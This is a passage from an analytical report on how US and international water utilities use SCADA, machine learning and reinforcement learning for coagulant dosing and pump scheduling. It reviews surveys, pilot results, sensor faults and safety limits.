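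An intruder able to rewrite the PLC's program could remove the shutdown or the block on restarting, unless the designers had wired them separately from the PLC. The daily visit and the hand controls would still help, because neither depends on the program. The board also calls, in one general sentence, for firewalls and other barriers to outside attackers.

The board's policy has no legal force by itself. Each state decides how to use it, and some states outside the region also follow the book. Wisconsin, a member, has written similar conditions into law. Its Administrative Code requires a manual override for all treatment operations, a daily visit, standby operators during unattended hours, and battery backup for the controls. Its list of alarms includes flooding, intrusion, loss of power, and a chemical feed above or below the desired range. The operations manual must name the people who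 will respond and describe their duties.

A regulator may allow a surface-water plant to run unattended overnight, but the town still needs an operator nearby. Running unattended saves labor by cutting night shifts, so it saves little at a small plant that already closes at five o'clock.

### How many systems have SCADA

The most useful evidence by system size comes from Massachusetts. In December 2021 the state's drinking water programme sent a cybersecurity questionnaire to all of its roughly 1,600 public water systems and gave them two weeks to reply. Hildick-Smith, Bulbul and Celona, in *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity Survey*, report 105 replies, or 7 percent. When asked whether their system required remote access to SCADA for operations or maintenance, 28 respondents (26 percent, according to the paper) marked the question as not applicable. The authors presume that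 these systems have no SCADA.

| People served | Systems in the state | Replies | Marked "N/A" | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 | 38 | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| 3,301 to 50,000 | 259 | 57 | 5 | 9% |
| 3,300 or fewer | about 1,300 | 35 | 22 | 63% |

The 26 percent understates the share of Massachusetts systems without SCADA, because a third of the largest systems replied to the survey but fewer than 3 percent of the smallest did. If each group's replies were typical of its group, a little over half of the 1,600 systems (about 840) would have no SCADA. The real share could be higher. Some small systems told the state they couldn't complete the survey because they use no computers, and Hildick-Smith and colleagues suspect that the utilities most interested in cybersecurity were the ones that answered.

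But the share of towns without SCADA could differ from the share of public water systems without it, even if the latter is half. Twenty-one of the 105 respondents were not community systems, and places such as campgrounds and schools are nearly always small. They could account for as many as 21 of the 22 small systems that marked the question as not applicable, so the survey doesn't establish how many villages run their water without SCADA. Any estimate also relies on a guess about what "N/A" meant. A small system with no SCADA to report could still be fairly high on the ladder of automation if it has a packaged treatment unit with a PLC.

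The pattern is similar in Delaware. A report from Delaware Health and Social Services, written in 2013 or later, found SCADA in use at all four of the state's large utilities but apparently at only six of its 31 small and medium ones. That would be 19 percent, a much lower share than among medium systems in Massachusetts. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Delaware report may be several years older and groups small and medium utilities together.

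*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023) cites a much higher figure from Wallis-Lage, an executive at a large engineering firm, who said in 2020 that 93 percent of North American water utilities have a SCADA system. This can't be true of all 49,000 American community systems if most small ones resemble those in Massachusetts or Delaware. But it is very close to the roughly 92 percent of medium and large Massachusetts respondents that apparently have SCADA. The 93 percent probably comes from a survey of industry professionals. If so, the respondents would mostly have worked for utilities big enough to employ several such professionals, and village operators seldom fill in industry surveys.

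Both kinds of figure can be right, because nearly all large utilities have SCADA and many small ones don't. The high figure is closer to the share of customers whose system has SCADA, since systems serving 3,300 or fewer people supply only about a tenth of community-system customers. Even if 63 percent of those small systems had no SCADA, they would account for only about 6 percent of customers. Larger systems without SCADA might add a similar share, but that estimate rests on six replies from Massachusetts.

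There seems to be no current national count of small systems by level of automation. EPA's Community Water System Survey samples systems of every size, but the 2006 edition is too old to describe today's controls. Asking a random sample of systems to place themselves on the scale in WaterISAC's questionnaire, and reporting the answers by system size, would reveal far more than a yes-or-no question about SCADA.

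Even then, utilities might not know the right answer. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the Water Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, surveyed about 600 employees of water and wastewater utilities nationwide. Only 37.9 percent of the utilities had identified all of their networked information technology, and another 21.7 percent were working on it. A manager who has never listed the equipment on the network may not know that a contractor left a modem on a pump controller.

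The Massachusetts officials also asked whether staff could run the whole system by hand if SCADA went down. A high percentage of respondents said they could, but the share was lower among small systems. This surprised Hildick-Smith and colleagues, who suggest that small systems may have bought cheaper and less flexible controls. The finding counts against the view that small systems are run by hand. A village may have one packaged unit that does everything, with no switches to bypass it.

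The officials then asked how often staff practise manual operation. Of the 61 systems that answered, 41 practised at least once a year and 20 chose "other". The paper questions how much of this practice was planned rather than forced on staff by breakdowns, and whether "manual" sometimes meant pressing buttons on a panel that still relied on a networked PLC. In that case, staff who lost the PLC would lose manual control too.

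### How many utilities use AI

Rapp and colleagues surveyed large American utilities about whether they had gone beyond SCADA and used AI. They found contact details for 366 of the 493 community systems in EPA's database that serve 100,000 people or more, and received 49 valid replies from 21 states. Twelve of the 49 utilities, or 24 percent, had used some form of AI, but none had a full-scale AI installation in continuous use.

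The twelve utilities were mostly experimenting with predictions, training models, running them by hand for analysis or connecting them to part of the system. Five had used AI in the distribution network, two in treatment, two in both and one in its reservoirs. They reported modest benefits. Three said AI had helped to automate a complex system, three said it had helped to integrate other technologies, and only two said it had saved money. One had wanted labour savings, automation and leak detection, but got only the labour savings.

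The sample is small, with a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points by the usual formula, even if the 49 were typical of the 493. Utilities with something to report about AI may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, some of those contacted did not understand what AI was or why anyone was asking them, and operators may use software that contains a learned model without knowing it. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover how utilities use language models now.

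The 493 systems in Rapp and colleagues' sampling frame are nearly the same group as the 500 or 600 that supply half of all customers. If none of them had a model in continuous operational use, then almost nobody's water depended on one at the time. The survey provides no evidence about the other 99 percent of systems, which the researchers left out partly because they thought large utilities were the most likely to have tried AI.

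Of the 37 respondents that had not used AI or were unsure, 25 planned to use it within five years or thought they might. But several respondents wanted to leave critical decisions to people, and one worried that staff who relied on AI would be unable to do their jobs if it went down in an emergency. Another wrote that a water system should never be "set on automatic". Rapp and colleagues suggest that AI could start with low-risk work that takes a lot of data, such as estimating the condition of pipes.

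Newer surveys mostly measure expectations and skills. In April, AWWA (2026) published a voluntary, anonymous survey of 2,171 people in the industry across North America. Fifty-six percent expected generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, to have some positive effect, and 49 percent said they had no policy governing AI use. Neither figure shows how many people use AI. According to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*, about two-thirds of the respondents worked at utilities with more than 10,000 connections and had at least 11 years' experience, so small systems again had little representation.

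Respondents to Black & Veatch's 2026 survey rated their expertise in data science and AI at an average of 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.33 for predictive modelling and simulation, an older skill. Seventy percent said they collected enough data, but only 19 percent thought they used it effectively. The AI score was low even though six in ten respondents already had a strategy for data or digital tools, and utilities without one presumably have even less expertise.

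WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (August 2026) described AI adoption as "almost nonexistent", based on a survey of 100 professionals. Asset management means deciding when to repair or replace pipes and pumps, so this result concerns planning rather than plant control. It is still a poor sign for adoption, because estimating the condition of pipes is one of the uses of AI that cautious operators say they would accept.

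The vendors' numbers are somewhat higher. Gadget's *Water management needs AI* cites an estimate from Xylem's 2025 trends report that about 15 percent of large water utilities worldwide use AI, with 30 percent expected to do so by 2026 and three-quarters of all utilities by 2035. "Use" could mean anything from a leak-detection trial to automatic dosing. Xylem also cites the market research firm Bluefield Research, which counted 107 AI initiatives led by utilities across five world regions in 2025. Bluefield will have missed some, but even ten times as many would be few in a sector where the United States alone has tens of thousands of systems.

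Agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps with little human input, is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the Water Research Foundation, which funds research for utilities, invited proposals to study it. The foundation's *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI* (2026) says utilities were "just beginning to pilot specific use cases". It gives the example of a system that processes map data and sends maintenance crews to places likely to flood. It suggests using generative AI for staff training, customer service, personnel work and reports, and requires a human in the loop in each pilot.

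The Water Research Foundation offered up to $200,000 for the project. It wanted researchers to catalogue the agentic applications in use and reproduce one "low-effort" example at another utility, because it thought it was too early for a full study of whether such systems can be reproduced. One of the foundation's earlier projects developed a framework for agents at two large utilities with technical staff, DC Water, which serves the capital, and HRSD, which treats sewage for much of coastal Virginia. The foundation hopes the new work will be especially valuable to small and medium utilities that have not yet tried either kind of AI.

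## Machine learning for chemical dosing

Plants that treat river water add coagulant, and the right dose can change within hours. Operators mostly choose the dose themselves, with help from a laboratory test. A machine learning model could choose it more often and use more measurements. Many published models have only predicted doses from old records, but a few plants in South Korea and Canada now let software set the dose.

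### What coagulant does

Most fine particles in river water carry a negative charge, so they repel one another and stay suspended. A coagulant, usually a salt of aluminium or iron, supplies positive charge that cancels theirs. Rapid mixing spreads the coagulant through the water, and slow stirring then lets the particles collide and grow into clumps heavy enough to settle or large enough for a filter to catch. Wastewater plants use the same chemicals, partly because the metal also turns dissolved phosphate into a solid.

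Too high a dose risks cloudy water, wastes money, produces more sludge and can clog filter membranes. Puer Liu's 2022 thesis on a pilot plant in Alberta, *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, cites a study of American plants in which chemicals made up 16 percent of operating and maintenance costs, behind only labour and electricity.

A plant that treats 10 million litres of water a day at a dose of 30 milligrams of coagulant per litre needs 300 kilograms of coagulant a day. If the flow halves, the feed must halve too. Engineers call this flow-proportional dosing, and a PLC can do it without machine learning, but the hard part is choosing the dose per litre.

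Operators usually choose the coagulant dose with a jar test. They fill several jars with raw water, add a different dose to each, stir them to imitate the plant's mixing, let the clumps settle and measure the turbidity of the water above. Suppose that 20 milligrams per litre leaves a turbidity of 2.5 units, 25 leaves 1.4, and 30 and 35 both leave 0.8. If the plant aims for 1 unit, 30 is the lowest of these doses that meets the target. The operator may set the pump to 35 anyway, because breaking a water quality rule is much worse than wasting some coagulant. Puer Liu reports that operators tend to add such a margin. Here the margin would use an extra 50 kilograms of coagulant a day, or about 18 tonnes a year.

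### Why the right dose is hard to hold

A jar test shows what the water needed when the operator took the sample. The best dose depends on suspended matter, acidity, temperature, dissolved organic matter and several other properties, which don't rise and fall together. Wei Liu's Norwegian doctoral thesis, *Enhancement of Coagulant Dosing Control in Water and Wastewater Treatment Processes* (2016), notes that nobody has found a generally accepted mathematical description of coagulation. At a wastewater plant, the best dose can change within 15 minutes.

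Feedback also comes too late to help much. If muddy water reaches the example plant at noon and takes three hours to pass through the settling tank, the turbidity meter at the outlet does not detect it until three o'clock. By then the plant has underdosed about 1.25 million litres. A controller that kept raising the dose until the outlet improved would then overdose the water, because each increase would take three hours to affect the reading.

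Most plants adjust their chemical doses infrequently. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023), a study of the drinking water plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, reports that operators typically change the dose no more than once a day. Between changes, the operators' safety margin protects the town.

### From the sensors to the dosing pump

A learned dosing controller starts with the usual feedforward measurements of the raw water, such as turbidity and temperature. The control system stores them along with the flow and the current dose. Software filters out missing or physically impossible values, such as a negative turbidity.

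Engineers then train a model on a year or more of these records. They can train it on the doses operators applied, so it predicts what an operator would choose for the same water, or train it to predict the turbidity of the settled water from the raw water and the dose. With the second approach, the software tries several doses in the model and picks the lowest one that meets the plant's target.

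In operation, the model receives new readings every few minutes or every hour and returns a dose, say 38 milligrams per litre. Ordinary code then adjusts the dose to fit limits the operators have set. These might allow any dose between 20 and 60 but no change larger than 3 at a time, so a plant dosing at 30 would go to 33. In advisory mode, this dose goes to an operator. In closed-loop control, it goes straight to the PLC, which calculates the feed rate (330 kilograms a day for the example plant) and adjusts the pump.

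### Copying the operators' margin

Training on past doses is convenient because every plant has them, but the model then learns the operators' caution along with their skill. The usual training method minimises the squared error, which makes the model predict the average dose that operators gave to similar water. That average is the dose the water needed plus the average safety margin the operators added. If the water needed 30 milligrams per litre and the operators always gave 35, a model with zero measured error would recommend 35, and the plant would keep wasting 50 kilograms a day.

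Researchers from the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) and Yonsei University tested a model of this type in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing in Drinking Water Treatment Plants* (2025). They used 8,303 hourly records from a plant that treats about 200,000 cubic metres a day, training the model on the earliest three-quarters and testing it on the rest. The model lets the effect of one input depend on another, so that turbidity, for example, can matter more at some levels of acidity. It then removes the terms that contribute little. Over all the records, its average error was 7.0 percent, or about 2 milligrams per litre on a dose of 30, compared with 8.6 percent for a plain linear formula.

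This is a good match to the plant's past doses, but it gives no evidence that the plant could have used less coagulant. One of the six inputs is the average dose over the previous day, and doses change slowly, so a model can score well by mostly repeating yesterday's dose. The formula does have a practical advantage over more complicated models, because operators can read the weight it gives to each measurement and object if one looks wrong.

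In *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model*, Huang, Chen and colleagues object to learning from human judgement because operators differ, and the inconsistency makes the settled water unstable. Averaging over many operators might reduce that inconsistency. A model that applies the typical operator's judgement every few minutes could also respond faster than any operator, even if it kept the margin.

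A model of settled-water turbidity can in principle identify the safety margin in coagulant doses and remove it. But cautious operators rarely try low doses, so the records contain little about their effects. Operators also raise the dose when river water quality is poor. If the sensors don't measure everything that makes it poor, the records will contain high doses alongside cloudy settled water, and the model may wrongly predict that more coagulant makes the water cloudier.

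The American engineering firm Carollo built models of both types for a plant in Texas. In *Enhancing coagulation prediction in water treatment* (2025), Zhang, Taylor and colleagues compared 14 models using more than 3,000 samples collected over three years. The models looked more accurate when the researchers picked the test samples at random than when they tested on a later period. The plant averaged nearly three samples a day, so the training data would often include a sample from the same day as a random test sample, sometimes one taken later. A working controller can't learn from future samples, so the later-period result is the one that matters to a utility. Studies that report only random splits probably overstate their models' accuracy.

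Zhang and colleagues responded by scoring how closely today's water resembles the water in the training data, and their software uses the score to choose among three models. They connected the software to the Texas plant's digital twin, a computer model that follows live data, where it only gives recommendations. The firm's summary reports better predictions but no saving in coagulant.

### Adding feedback

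All of these models use only feedforward control. Wei Liu extended a feedforward system for wastewater plants to drinking water and tested it at full scale at two plants in Haining, China. The system calculates the dose from several online measurements, using a formula that engineers fit to each plant's data. At one plant, Liu compared a treatment line under the new system with a conventional line. This is a stronger design than comparing one year with the next, because both lines treat the same river water.

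The new system kept the quality of settled water steadier than flow-proportional dosing did and, at best, used 10 percent less coagulant. Flow-proportional dosing is an easy baseline to beat because it ignores water quality. DOSCON, which supplied the control system, also funded the research.

Liu then used feedback from the outlet turbidity meter to correct the dose. The corrected doses ranged from 66 to 197 percent of the uncorrected ones, and coagulant use fell by a further 3.7 to 15.5 percent. These figures seem to come from passive tests, in which the software calculated doses without applying them; if so, the additional saving is an estimate. To avoid the hours of delay at the outlet, Liu also developed a "software sensor" that predicts the outlet turbidity from the raw water and the dose. It worked well within the plant's normal range, but the plant still needs the real meter to correct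 errors in the predictions.

### Hwaseong and the other Korean plants

K-water, South Korea's state water company, runs the largest closed-loop programme. Its *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a pilot, completed in April 2022, at the company's plant in Hwaseong, where AI both monitors and operates the equipment. The plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day, enough for several hundred thousand people.

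*K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by a K-water employee, describes how the dosing works. Under the old method, operators tested the water in the plant's laboratory, looked up a dose in a reference table and set it by hand, so they took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river. The new software classifies the raw water into one of ten types by its temperature, acidity, turbidity and conductivity. It has separate models for conditions such as heavy rain, high turbidity and excess algae. The chosen model predicts a dose, the control system applies it, and the software adjusts it based on the resulting water quality. K-water's AI repeats its analysis every one to five minutes and uses one to three years of past data. Similar models choose the speed of the mixing paddles, the chlorine dose and the timing of sludge removal.

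Published figures for the savings differ. K-water puts the reduction in chemical costs at more than 4 percent. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from an international scheme that certifies infrastructure, gives a 14 percent reduction in chemical use. Shin's slides list the 4 percent beside a project costing $420,000, apparently the first trial, so later improvements could explain part of the gap. But the Blue Dot page gives no baseline for the 14 percent, and it also lists a carbon reduction of 117 percent, which makes sense only as a share of some target. The lower figure seems safer, and it is roughly what one might expect from software that learned largely from the operators' own doses.

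K-water planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, and Shin lists them as established. The company expects to save $1.94 million a year on coagulant and disinfectant. When Blue Dot Network certified Hwaseong in late 2025, it still described the total savings across the 43 plants as a projection, and nobody appears to have published results for individual plants. If most of the 43 now dose automatically, they are by far the largest group of plants that use machine learning to control dosing. They would also share one owner and one software platform, so a mistake in an update could reach all of them.

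The Hwaseong plant is still staffed, although software calculates its chemical doses. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in those calculations as minimal, but counts 25 employees at the plant, who work shifts in teams of four. A dosing model takes over one task from staff who also repair equipment, handle deliveries and watch the filters.

Other Korean utilities are adopting similar systems. Daejeon's waterworks planned to put automatic AI-based coagulant dosing into full operation at its Wolpyeong plant in May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. In December 2025, KICT announced that it had demonstrated autonomous treatment control with lower chemical use, the newspaper reported in *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. The city of Guri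 told the newspaper in *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings* that a wastewater plant there used 14 percent less chemical during trial operation of an AI system than before the system was installed. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from the software rather than from changes in the sewage or the weather.

### Learning by trial in Drayton Valley

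Drayton Valley has about 8,000 people, so its water system would count as small in the United States. It has a closed-loop dosing system largely because researchers at the University of Alberta spent years working with its plant. The researchers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours those that bring more reward. Unlike a model trained on operators' doses, such a system can find that a lower dose works, but it has to try some doses that don't work in the process.

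Puer Liu tested the method on a small pilot plant resembling the main one. Every three seconds the software could raise or lower the coagulant pump's rate by 0.5 millilitres a minute, or leave it unchanged, within a range of 0 to 10. The first reward function subtracted points for coagulant use and for any turbidity above 0.3 units in the filtered water. In winter, when ice covers the river and the water is clean, the software learned in all five runs to cut the dose to zero.

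That answer was correct for the reward as written, but the reward ignored organic matter. Coagulant also removes organic matter, which would otherwise use up the chlorine that protects the water in the pipes. Engineers and operators pointed this out to the researchers, and Liu then lowered the turbidity threshold to 0.1 units and added a penalty for organic matter. Under the new reward, the penalty for running the pump at 5 millilitres a minute is 0.5 points. The penalty for a turbidity of 0.2 is 111.11 × (0.2 − 0.1) + 5, or about 16 points. The penalty for running the pump at full speed is only 1 point, so the software should use almost any dose needed to keep the water clear.

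On the harder task, the software at first showed no improvement in ten hours. A change in dose began to affect the organic matter in the filtered water after about 30 minutes, and the effect took three hours to level off. Because the software acted every three seconds, it took 600 more actions before the first result appeared, and it couldn't link the result to the action that caused it. When Liu limited it to one action every three minutes, only ten actions fell within the delay, and the reward rose. Liu warned that this improvement came from a single run and might be due to luck or better river water.

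RL Core, a company co-founded by Martha White of the University of Alberta, later began supplying a commercial version, software that changes the coagulant setpoint at the town's plant within limits set by the operators. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported in June that the software was running on servers at the site and also adjusted how often the plant washed its filters. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* compares the software with operators' dosing in 2025 and reports that chemical costs fell by 13 percent and the average response time fell from twelve hours to one. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* repeats the 13 percent figure, but as a reduction in chemical use instead of cost, and says the plant wasted 15 percent less water washing its filters.

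An operator who adjusts the dose once a day would take about twelve hours on average to respond to a change in the river, so the faster response is believable, and much of it probably comes from checking more often. The 13 percent is harder to judge because neither account describes how the comparison was made. A fair comparison would have to allow for differences in the river between the periods or use a parallel line, as at Haining. In a 2026 press release from RLCore (the company's current spelling), the town's head of infrastructure also reports lower chemical use. All of these accounts come from the seller, the customer or organisations promoting the project, and no independent evaluation seems to exist.

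In 2026 RLCore launched RLTune, a general product that learns from a year or two of a plant's records and then keeps learning as it runs. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, White compares it to an intern who changes the dosing rate every five minutes because no operator has time to. Operators can take over at any moment, and the company's chief executive gives the example of a football game, which an operator knows will raise the load on the plant but the software does not account for. *From Research to Reality*, by Amii, the Alberta institute that supported the research, lists three water and wastewater sites that have RLCore's technology.

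Academic work at Drayton Valley remains more cautious than the product. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes software that predicts sensor readings at a pilot plant and takes no actions. The aim was to find a way to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how quickly a model adjusts, before the model goes live. No simulator of the plant exists, so the researchers built a substitute from its records. The best version produced realistic membrane pressures for 30,000 steps, or about eight hours, but did less well on other sensors. Ordinary neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. A dosing controller at this plant would still have to learn to handle most storms during live operation.

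The table sets out the main tests. A test counts as offline if the model worked only on stored data.

| Source and plant | Baseline | Result | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Coagulant Dosing*, Korea | Plain linear formula | Error of 7.0% against 8.6% in matching past doses | Offline |
| Zhang and colleagues, Texas | 14 models against one another | Less accurate on later data than on random samples | Advisory |
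| Wei Liu, Haining | Flow-proportional dosing | Up to 10% less coagulant | Closed loop in the active tests |
| Puer Liu, Drayton Valley pilot | None | Cut the dose to zero in winter; no gain in ten hours on the harder task | Closed loop |
| RL Core, Drayton Valley | Operators' dosing | 13% lower chemical costs | Closed loop within operators' limits |
| K-water, Hwaseong | Not stated | More than 4% lower chemical costs | Closed loop |

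None of these closed-loop plants is in the United States, where Rapp and colleagues' survey of large utilities found no full-scale AI in continuous use. RL Core's newer sites may change that.

### Chlorine, and plants with little data

Chlorine is easier to dose than coagulant in that a meter can show within minutes how much remains in the water. But chlorine keeps reacting in the pipes for hours or days, faster in warm weather, and enough must be left when the water reaches the last house, which makes the right dose harder to set than for coagulant. K-water's software estimates part of this loss from the temperature and from chlorine readings along the plant.

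Control across a whole network of pipes is at an earlier stage. An AI conference held a first competition on it in 2025. *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (Monsia, Francon and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from one entry. The method evolves many candidate controllers and keeps the ones that best balance competing goals, such as keeping enough chlorine at every tap and using little overall.

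Small systems have a more basic problem, which is too little data. The Drayton Valley plant records 480 sensor channels every second, which gives over 31 million sets of readings a year, while a village that takes one chlorine reading a day gets 365. A model can't learn much from 365 numbers, especially if the well water hardly changes and the operator rarely adjusts the pump. It would also have little to improve, because the village's main dosing risk is an empty bleach tank or a jammed feed pump, and a cheap level alarm deals with that better than a prediction.

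### When the readings or the river mislead the model

Janjua and colleagues show that sensor readings at Drayton Valley grow noisy as moisture and grime build up, then settle after an operator cleans the instrument. A model can mistake either change for a change in the river. The software adds too much chemical if a fouled meter shows clear water as cloudy, and too little if it shows cloudy water as clear, which is when the town needs protection.

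Missing readings can be worse. Puer Liu's pilot-plant software replaced them with zero, a common practice in machine learning, so it couldn't tell a missing reading from a real zero. A dead turbidity meter would have registered as perfectly clean water. The old 4-to-20-milliamp signal avoids this mistake because it never uses zero milliamps for a real reading. Wei Liu proposed checking each instrument against the value the others imply, and found that this caught more errors than checking whether readings were within their normal range.

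Faults can also lie between the software and the pump. The first version of Puer Liu's software wrote its commands to the setpoint for the maximum dose instead of the one for the dose itself. The pump's rate depended on the ratio of the two, so lowering the maximum made the pump run faster. The software learned to work with this reversed control, and the researchers only found the bug later. At a full-size plant, an operator who lowered the maximum as a safety measure would have increased the dose.

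Storms cause trouble for dosing models because records contain few of them. In the Korean study, the linear formula's errors increased markedly when turbidity exceeded 30 units or the water was colder than 10 degrees. In Wei Liu's active tests, settled-water turbidity swung widely during storms, which was one reason for adding feedback. A similarity score like the one at the Texas plant can at least warn operators that the model was not trained on such water. The warning is most useful if somebody is on duty to run a jar test.

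The river also changes slowly. Spring melt brings mud and organic matter to Drayton Valley every year, but over longer periods the riverbed shifts and farmers upstream change what they put on their fields. Janjua and colleagues found that a model that kept learning in operation predicted better than the same model frozen after training. But if a sensor drifts, a model that keeps learning adapts to the false readings as readily as to a real change. Engineers also end up running a different model from the one they tested and approved.

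Utilities contain these errors mainly by limiting the dose and how fast it can change. The limits can't be very tight. Wei Liu's feedback corrections reached 197 percent of the original dose, so a plant that normally uses 30 milligrams per litre might have to allow nearly 60 during a storm. A faulty model could then nearly double the dose on a clear day and stay within the limits. It could also stay within them by dosing at 20 when the river water needed 45, which is more dangerous. Engineers can reduce the risk of underdosing by making the lower limit rise with turbidity, but that requires a working turbidity meter.

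If the model stops or its inputs fail the checks, the PLC can fall back to a fixed dose of coagulant per litre of water. An operator would set this dose somewhat high, for the same reason that operators add a margin now. It can work for hours while water quality is steady but not through a storm, so the fallback also has to set off an alarm. The turbidity meters on the filters can still trigger a shutdown, provided the dosing software can't change their readings or alarm levels. With that separation, faulty or hijacked software could waste coagulant and force a shutdown, but getting badly filtered water into the pipes unnoticed would be much harder.

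## Learned scheduling of pumps and control of aeration

Pumping suits software better than chemical dosing does, because a tank's level responds quickly and a utility can save money by pumping at a different time of day without changing how it treats the water. Dutch companies began letting forecasting software set the output of their waterworks in the 2000s, and by 2012 most of the country's drinking water came from systems run this way. Learned control of aeration at wastewater plants is much rarer, although aeration uses a large share of their electricity.

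### The cost of lifting water

The electrical power a pump needs is P = ρgQH/η, where ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), Q is the flow, H is the height the pump must overcome, including an allowance for friction, and η is the combined efficiency of the pump and its motor. A pump that lifts 0.05 cubic metres of water a second by 60 metres at 75 percent efficiency needs 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.05 × 60 / 0.75 = 39,240 watts, or about 39 kilowatts.

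In ten hours this pump lifts 1,800 cubic metres, a day's supply for nearly 5,000 Americans, and uses 392 kilowatt-hours. The electricity costs $78 at a day rate of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and $39 at a night rate of $0.10. A town that moved all ten hours from day to night would save about $39 a day, or $14,000 a year. A village that pumped a tenth as much to the same height would save about $1,400 a year.

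Few towns could save the full amount, because few pump only during expensive hours. If this one already pumped 500 of its 1,800 cubic metres at night, the saving would fall to about $10,000. The tower also has to be big enough. If customers draw 1,300 cubic metres during the hours when power is expensive, the tower must hold that much on top of its emergency reserve, or the pump must run during some of those hours.

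### Choosing the hours

Engineers treat pump scheduling as an optimisation problem. They choose which pumps run in each hour t to minimise the day's electricity cost, the sum of cₜ × Pₜ, where cₜ is the electricity price and Pₜ is the energy the pumps use in that hour. The volume of water in the tank follows Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + Qₜ − Dₜ, where Qₜ is the water pumped in and Dₜ is the water customers use. The volume must stay between a minimum and a maximum, and every customer needs enough pressure. The tank must also end the day about as full as it began, because otherwise the cheapest plan would run it down.

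A single pump that is either on or off in each of 24 hours has 2²⁴ possible schedules, or about 17 million. Four such pumps have 16²⁴, or roughly 8 × 10²⁸. The pumps also affect one another. Two pumps pushing water into the same main work against more friction than one does, and a fuller tank raises the height to which all of them must lift water.

Operators of real plants have goals besides reducing cost. Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022), in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, published a simulator and three years of minute-by-minute records from a plant where people control four pumps. The plant's two tanks hold 16,000 cubic metres, and the operators keep at least 4,800 for emergencies. They fill the tanks before the daily peak and then let the level drop, so that fresh water replaces old. They also switch pumps rarely, because frequent starts wear them out. A schedule based only on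 the electricity price might leave stale water in the tanks or start a pump twenty times a day.

### Switches and timetables

Suppose the example town has a tower with 2,000 cubic metres above its reserve, and cheap power from nine in the evening until seven in the morning. A level switch responds only to the water level, so it starts the pump some time after the morning rush has drawn the tower down, when power is expensive. In *Higher energy efficiency and better water quality*, Bakker, Verberk and colleagues found that production under level control roughly follows demand, two to four hours later. The switch can cope with surprises because it reacts to a fall in the level whatever the cause. WaterWorld's *Optimizing Operations* describes wells at Aqua America, now part of Essential Utilities, that start automatically when hot weather lowers the water level in the tanks. A level switch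 fails mainly because of its sensor. If the reading sticks at "full", the pump stays off and the tower runs dry.

A timetable that runs the pump from nine at night until seven in the morning achieves the whole saving on an ordinary day, and setting it requires the tariff and a good estimate of normal demand. In a heatwave the town might use 2,400 cubic metres a day, about 1,730 of them during the expensive hours. If the tower were full at the start of those hours on the first hot day, it would hold 270 cubic metres at the end of them. Pumping overnight would refill it only to about 1,400, because customers also use water at night, and it would fall to its reserve level during the second evening. Most utilities would therefore add a level switch that overrides the timetable.

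Pump timetables work better when the operator knows the demand in advance. The Central Arizona Project pumps Colorado River water along a 335-mile canal to Phoenix and Tucson. According to WaterWorld, its customers order water 24 hours ahead, and staff use the orders to schedule when pumps start and stop. A town's residents don't order water in advance, so a utility that wants the same advantage has to forecast demand.

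### Planning with a forecast

In model predictive control, software reads the tank level, forecasts demand for the next day or two and calculates the best schedule that keeps the tank within its limits. It carries out only the first step of that schedule, then repeats the process with new readings. For the first hot day, a forecast based on the weather and recent use might predict demand of 2,400 cubic metres. The pump needs 13.3 hours to deliver that, so the software would schedule all ten cheap hours and about three expensive ones.

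Often only the forecast comes from machine learning. The tank balance is arithmetic and the search for a schedule is ordinary optimisation, so an engineer can inspect both.

The method fails when the forecast or the model of the network is wrong, and minimizing cost makes it sensitive to small errors. The cheapest plan usually lets the water level in the tower fall exactly to its minimum just before cheap power begins. If customers use 50 cubic metres more than forecast, the level drops below the minimum.

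In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong the forecast and the network model could be. Their software then looks for a plan that respects the limits for every error within that range. The plan includes rules for correcting the pump flow as errors appear, so it doesn't need a large fixed margin. On a computer model of Randers, a medium-sized Danish town, the method kept to the limits better than predictive controllers that ignored errors or only tightened the limits, at a similar cost. They also reduced the computing work, so that doubling the number of steps in the plan multiplies the work by 8 instead of 64.

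Simpler or shorter forecasts can work better than more complicated or longer ones. *Multi-resolution model predictive control with real-time demand forecasting for water distribution networks* (2025) reports that auto-regressive models, which extrapolate from recent readings, outperformed neural networks when demand suddenly departed from its usual daily pattern. Olsson cites research in which looking three hours ahead gave better control than looking twelve hours ahead.

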